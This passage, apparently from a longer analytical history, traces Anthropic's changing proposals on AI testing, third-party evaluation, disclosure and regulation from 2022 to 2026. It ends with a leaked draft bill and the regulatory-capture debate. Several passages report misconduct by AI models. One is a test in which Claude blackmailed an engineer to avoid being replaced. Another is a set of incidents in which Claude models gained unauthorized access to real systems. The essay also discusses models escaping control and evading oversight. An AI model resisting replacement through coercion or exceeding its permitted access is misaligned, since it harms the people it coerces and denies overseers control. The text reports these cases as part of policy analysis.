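None of this stops a model's release. Stopping one requires a standard the model must meet and someone with the power to enforce it. Anthropic has changed its position on enforceable standards more than once.

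### From funding to compulsory tests, 2022–2023

In his 2022 testimony, Clark repeated his earlier requests for regular measurement and for tests developed by NIST. He suggested that NIST send teams to find where companies and universities most lacked good tests, and then build those tests. He no longer mentioned the OTA or norms for researchers. He now supported a National AI Research Resource, a public computing facility for academics, because few universities could afford to study the largest models. He also wanted the government to monitor AI abroad so that it would know whether the United States was ahead. He pointed out that the Chinese company Huawei had replicated GPT-3 within a year of OpenAI's paper.

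Clark was open about what Anthropic might gain from public tests. He said the company tried to use every outside test it could find and "really can't get enough of them". He also disclosed in a footnote that one of Anthropic's models had written most of his conclusion.

In April 2023, Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* proposed raising the budget of NIST's AI programmes by $15 million and adding 22 posts, which would double their staff. NIST had already requested $5 million of this and about 11 of the posts. Clark had told senators that training a single advanced model could cost tens of millions of dollars. With the proposed funding, NIST could build a voluntary testbed for language models, similar to its face recognition tests, where developers could find problems before release.

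Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), a post about the same proposal, described the ability to measure AI as "both an enabler and a prerequisite" of effective regulation. Hurd and Kelly took much the same view in 2018, and Anthropic's version also risks delaying regulation.

In June 2023, before the tests were ready, Anthropic sent recommendations to the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. *Charting a path to AI accountability* summarises them. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to let outside experts attack it to find weaknesses. The developer would also have to disclose its test methods and results, though not necessarily to the public, and register large training runs with its government before they began. If a model crossed an agreed risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify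 regulators. Under the 2021 monitoring paper's proposal, by contrast, government would have seen only what a customer could see.

In July 2023, two of Anthropic's founders spoke to governments within a week of each other. Clark (2023), in *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, told the UN Security Council that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies. He compared AI to a form of labour that a few firms could create and sell, which would give them great political influence. He said there were no standards for testing the most advanced systems, so companies had "an information advantage" over governments. He argued that sensible regulation would start with the ability to evaluate AI, and that without that ability the world risked regulatory capture.

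In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) went further, telling a Senate subcommittee that new models should pass safety tests during development and again before release, with NIST overseeing the process. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and said this "may be a necessary outcome". Clark said nothing like this to Congress when he represented OpenAI.

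Amodei's case depended on how quickly he expected AI to improve. He said developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, and that chips doubled in speed every one to two years. These figures imply that computing power was growing 2.8-fold to 10-fold a year, compared with nearly 11-fold at the rate Brockman gave in 2018. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts and found that existing models could help with some difficult steps towards a biological weapon, but only incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models could fill in all the missing steps within two to three years.

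In May 2025, 22 months later, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help of this kind. This is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because Anthropic had not found that the model could give such help. It also illustrates Amodei's admission to senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. A law that requires models to pass tests depends on the quality of those tests, so he wanted Congress to fund measurement research while regulating. That is better than delaying regulation until the research is finished.

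### A more cautious position in 2024

Clark was back in Washington in January 2024 and told Axios (2024) that Anthropic wanted to be "quite honest brokers" of information. In March, the company published its longest account of testing, in which it was less sure than Amodei had been about what the law should require.

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) predicted that some form of third-party testing would eventually be legally required for widely used models. But Anthropic thought nobody yet knew which tests would be appropriate, and wanted companies to do practice runs first. It wanted the regime to cover only the largest systems. The company said it would advocate the "minimal viable policy" because laws are hard to remove.

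The tests would have two stages. Developers would first run a quick automated test, designed to miss as few dangers as possible even if it raised many false alarms. Experts would then examine only the flagged models. If expert testing costs $500,000 a model and the automated test flags 20 of 100 models, the second stage costs $10 million instead of $50 million. The saving depends on the automated test missing nothing important, which is hard to guarantee for a new kind of danger.

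Anthropic expected private firms, universities and governments to share the work of testing models. Firms might test other firms' models, much as accountants audit companies' books. Governments would run the tests that required classified knowledge, such as checking whether a model could speed up work on a biological weapon.

That summer, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over poor safety practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic asked for changes that included removing this power. After legislators weakened the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic had thus opposed one form of government power over developers two years before the Commerce Department restricted its models.

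By late 2024 Anthropic wanted transparency about safety policies, incentives for better security, and simple, focused rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes for Regulations as Britain Launches AI Testing Platform*. It preferred a federal law but thought states might have to act if Congress was too slow. It took the pace of AI seriously. In a year, the share of problems its models solved on a software engineering test had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent.

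### The blackmail test and the case for disclosure

In May 2025 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. In one test, Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI model, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails described the replacement as sharing Claude's values, Claude tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 percent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so this figure is weak evidence of how often Claude would do this in ordinary use.

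A month later, members of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked Clark about the test and about AGI. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said that nobody should release AGI, American or Chinese, until people knew it was safe. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked about losing control of AI, an idea Comstock had called far-fetched in 2018. Tokuda wanted to know whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with.

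Clark told the committee that Anthropic expected transformative AI by the end of 2026 and that the country needed a federal solution. In its recommendations to the White House that March, Anthropic had said it expected systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027. Clark also said that if a system occasionally tries blackmail, nobody would want it to design its own successor. This explained clearly why a rare fault could matter, and was more specific than his 2019 reply to Sherman's question about the Neanderthals.

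No federal law required Anthropic to publish the blackmail result. An agency with a customer account would probably not have found it, and a less open company could have withheld it and avoided the questions. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts the companies that disclose most at a disadvantage, which is a good argument for requiring it of every company.

On 7 July 2025, six days after the Senate voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed requiring the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce severe risks. They would also have to publish a system card for each model, and lying about whether they followed their framework would be illegal. Anthropic suggested, as examples, that the rule might cover companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research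 or capital.

These proposals left out much of what Anthropic had wanted in 2023. Developers would not have to submit to outside tests, register training runs or meet a safety standard, so a developer could comply while promising and doing very little, as long as it was honest about that.

Anthropic's explanation was that government standards would be rigid and that evaluation methods become outdated within months. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one for dropping third-party testing, since Congress could require outside evaluation and let an agency update the methods.

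California adopted a similar approach in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic endorsed the law because it required transparency about risks but let developers choose their safety measures, and because it spared smaller companies unnecessary burdens. Anthropic also kept asking for federal rules. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for safety testing but called transparency standards a crucial next step.

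### The 2026 framework

Anthropic asked for much more in June 2026. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduced two proposals, one on advanced AI and one on the economy. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that transparency alone was "not sufficient".

The framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, about half of what GPT-4 needed, and that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a report on these risks at least every six months, including risks from models they used only internally.

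An independent evaluator would then publish a review of each developer's report. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the company's most capable models and be free to disagree publicly. Anthropic wanted government to set standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. An agency could rate evaluators and assign them at random to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. Government might eventually do the evaluations itself.

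| Date of proposal | Government measurement | Third-party testing | Disclosure by developers | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | More funding | Voluntary | Not requested | Not requested |
| April 2023 | $15 million more for NIST | Voluntary | Not requested | Not requested |
| June 2023 | More funding | Required before release | Required, possibly in confidence | Above a risk threshold |
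| July 2023 (Amodei) | More funding | Required before release | Not requested | For models that fail tests |
| March 2024 | More funding | Required eventually | Not requested | Only through future required tests |
| July 2025 | Not covered | Not requested | Required in public | Not requested |
| June 2026 | More capacity | Required regularly | Required in public | Several options |

In 2023 Anthropic wanted outsiders to attack every advanced model before its release. The 2026 framework calls for outside review "regularly," so an evaluator could finish its review in January, the developer could release a much stronger model in February, and the public might have no outside assessment of that model until July. The developer would have to publish a system card in February, but the card would contain the developer's own findings.

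Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to government, but loss of control would count only if it caused death or injury. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The proposal might not have required the company to report them unless a model had also deceived Anthropic to evade its controls or someone had suffered serious harm.

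Anthropic was less definite about how government should stop a dangerous release. An agency might impose fines, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of this power, the agency might have to go to court, act only on listed violations, and treat equally capable models alike. Anthropic announced these proposals two days before the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable, so the safeguards were not a response to those restrictions.

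### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework. The bill was considerably weaker than the framework on several points.

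*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The department could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the department would have to persuade a federal court.

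Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Unlike FRONTIER, Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

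The rule on fees does not prevent this. If one evaluator charges $2 million for eight weeks of work and another charges $500,000 for one week, a developer in a hurry will choose the second. That evaluator is paid regardless of what it finds, but it still has a strong incentive to remain easy to work with. Anthropic had described this danger in June and suggested random assignment and a shared industry fund as possible safeguards.

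The draft would also make judges decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but not how failing to block it would harm the public. This may matter less than Calvin fears, because the department's whole case would be about harm to the public. The delay is a bigger problem, because a company could release a dangerous model while officials were still preparing their evidence.

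In June Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal regime at least as strong as the best measures in its framework. The draft bill would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting without meeting that condition. It would also give the Commerce Department no way to tighten the standards later. Hashim did, however, consider its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than FRONTIER's.

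Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft bill need not contain a company's ideal policy, but thought it a bad sign that Anthropic would offer this one as a starting point. His criticism is fair because negotiations usually weaken a company's opening offer further.

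### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic has asked government to measure AI and has also started to measure some of AI's effects itself. Clark had been unable to give Kelly or Sherrill any figure for AI's effect on jobs. In February 2025, the company launched the Anthropic Economic Index, which studies the work people do with Claude.

For the first report, researchers used software to sort about a million conversations by subject without reading them individually. They matched each one to a task in the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. About 37 percent of the conversations concerned computing and mathematics. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in roughly 36 percent of occupations, but for at least three quarters of the tasks in only 4 percent.

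The researchers also separated automation, in which Claude does a task for someone, from augmentation, in which it helps them do it. Automation accounted for 43 percent of the conversations. In the eight months to September 2025, the share in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27 to 39 percent. Clark had wanted this kind of repeated measurement since his time on the AI Index.

The Index still would not have given Sherrill a number. If the Index showed that accountants had doubled their use of Claude, their firms could have dismissed half their staff, or kept everyone and taken on more clients. To find out which, an economist needs employment records, which the government has and Anthropic does not. The Index also leaves out people who use other companies' models, and a conversation about programming may come from a student rather than someone employed as a programmer.

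*Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was committing an initial $200 million to research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, more than 13 times the funding increase it had requested for NIST in 2023. Anthropic's Economic Index is useful, but the company holds the conversations and decides what to publish, so the index increases the public's dependence on industry data, a dependence Clark had criticised in 2019.

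Anthropic has tried to reduce a similar dependence in safety testing. On 15 October 2026, the day before Politico published the draft bill, the company announced that six METR employees had access much like that of its own staff. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can demand narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

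The arrangement is much more demanding than the draft bill, which would have let an evaluator certify itself. But METR has less power than bank examiners, who work for regulators that can order changes and whom a bank cannot tell to leave. METR is a nonprofit that is there because Anthropic agreed to it, and it cannot delay a release. The agreement also provides no information about competitors that refuse to make one.

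### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Clark described his fear of what AI might become. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he thought was hurting startups.

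Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from SB 53's requirements. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The exemption largely answers the complaint about startups. If a law costs $10 million a year to comply with and has the same exemption, a startup below the threshold pays nothing, a company with $500 million in revenue pays 2 percent of it, and one with $7 billion pays about 0.14 percent. A medium-sized competitor just above the threshold is therefore at the greatest disadvantage.

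But critics can make a better case than Sacks did without assuming that anyone at Anthropic is insincere. Anthropic knows more about advanced AI than the officials it advises, as Clark acknowledged at the UN, so it can influence which dangers they worry about and which tests they adopt. It also tends to recommend what it already does. In its 2025 response to a draft report from California's AI working group, Anthropic noted that many of the recommendations matched its existing practices. When a law requires those practices, Anthropic's costs barely change but those of less careful competitors rise. A modest law can also reduce the pressure on Congress to pass a strict one, especially if it overrides state laws.

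Anthropic's interests are most obvious on open models. In its 2024 essay, Anthropic wrote that if future models could enable serious misuse, anyone releasing such a model openly would have to make it resistant to modification. It conceded that its proposed precautions would be "inherently very costly", a cost Anthropic would avoid because it mainly sells access to closed models. The company admitted that it was "not an impartial actor" and argued that legitimate third parties should decide which misuses were unacceptable.

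Anthropic's best general defence, made in the same essay, is that third-party testing reduces the risk of capture because it builds expertise outside large companies, whereas industry consortia may favour expensive rules that only big firms can afford. This is persuasive if testers have their own money and can publish freely. The June 2026 framework would let them publish most of what they find, but it only suggests public or pooled funding. The defence is much weaker if each developer chooses and pays a tester who needs no licence, as under the draft bill.

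Anthropic also has more to lose from regulation than OpenAI did in 2019, when Clark wrote that he could be blunt because OpenAI had no products. By October 2025, according to Amodei, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $7 billion a year, so any rule that delays a release could be expensive. Because some of Anthropic's requests would hurt its business, they are better evidence of what it would sacrifice for safety than OpenAI's requests, which had cost OpenAI almost nothing.

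Who would bear the expense and risk of each proposal is therefore useful evidence. Taxpayers would have paid for expanding NIST, and every developer could have used the tests. Required disclosure means little extra work for Anthropic because it already publishes most of the information. Compulsory tests before release would take Anthropic time and money, and Amodei accepted in 2023 that they might slow the whole industry. Under the draft bill, the public would bear more of the risk, because a dangerous model could stay on sale while the Commerce Department tried to convince a judge.

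Hashim concluded that business interests had prevailed over safety, and that the bill was a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. The second explanation has some merit. Officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models without a published standard, so the company had good reason to want a court involved. It might also have feared that a hostile department would refuse licences to evaluators the department disliked. But fear of the government doesn't explain why the draft let each developer pay its own evaluator, which mainly benefits developers.

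The revised bill will be better evidence of Anthropic's motives than either side's account of them. The charge of capture will look weaker if the company adds the standards and independent funding for evaluators that it suggested in June and stops trying to override stronger state laws, but stronger if it changes only the wording that attracted the most criticism. Anthropic would also have a much better claim to be seeking real oversight if METR published something that threatened a profitable release and kept its access afterwards.
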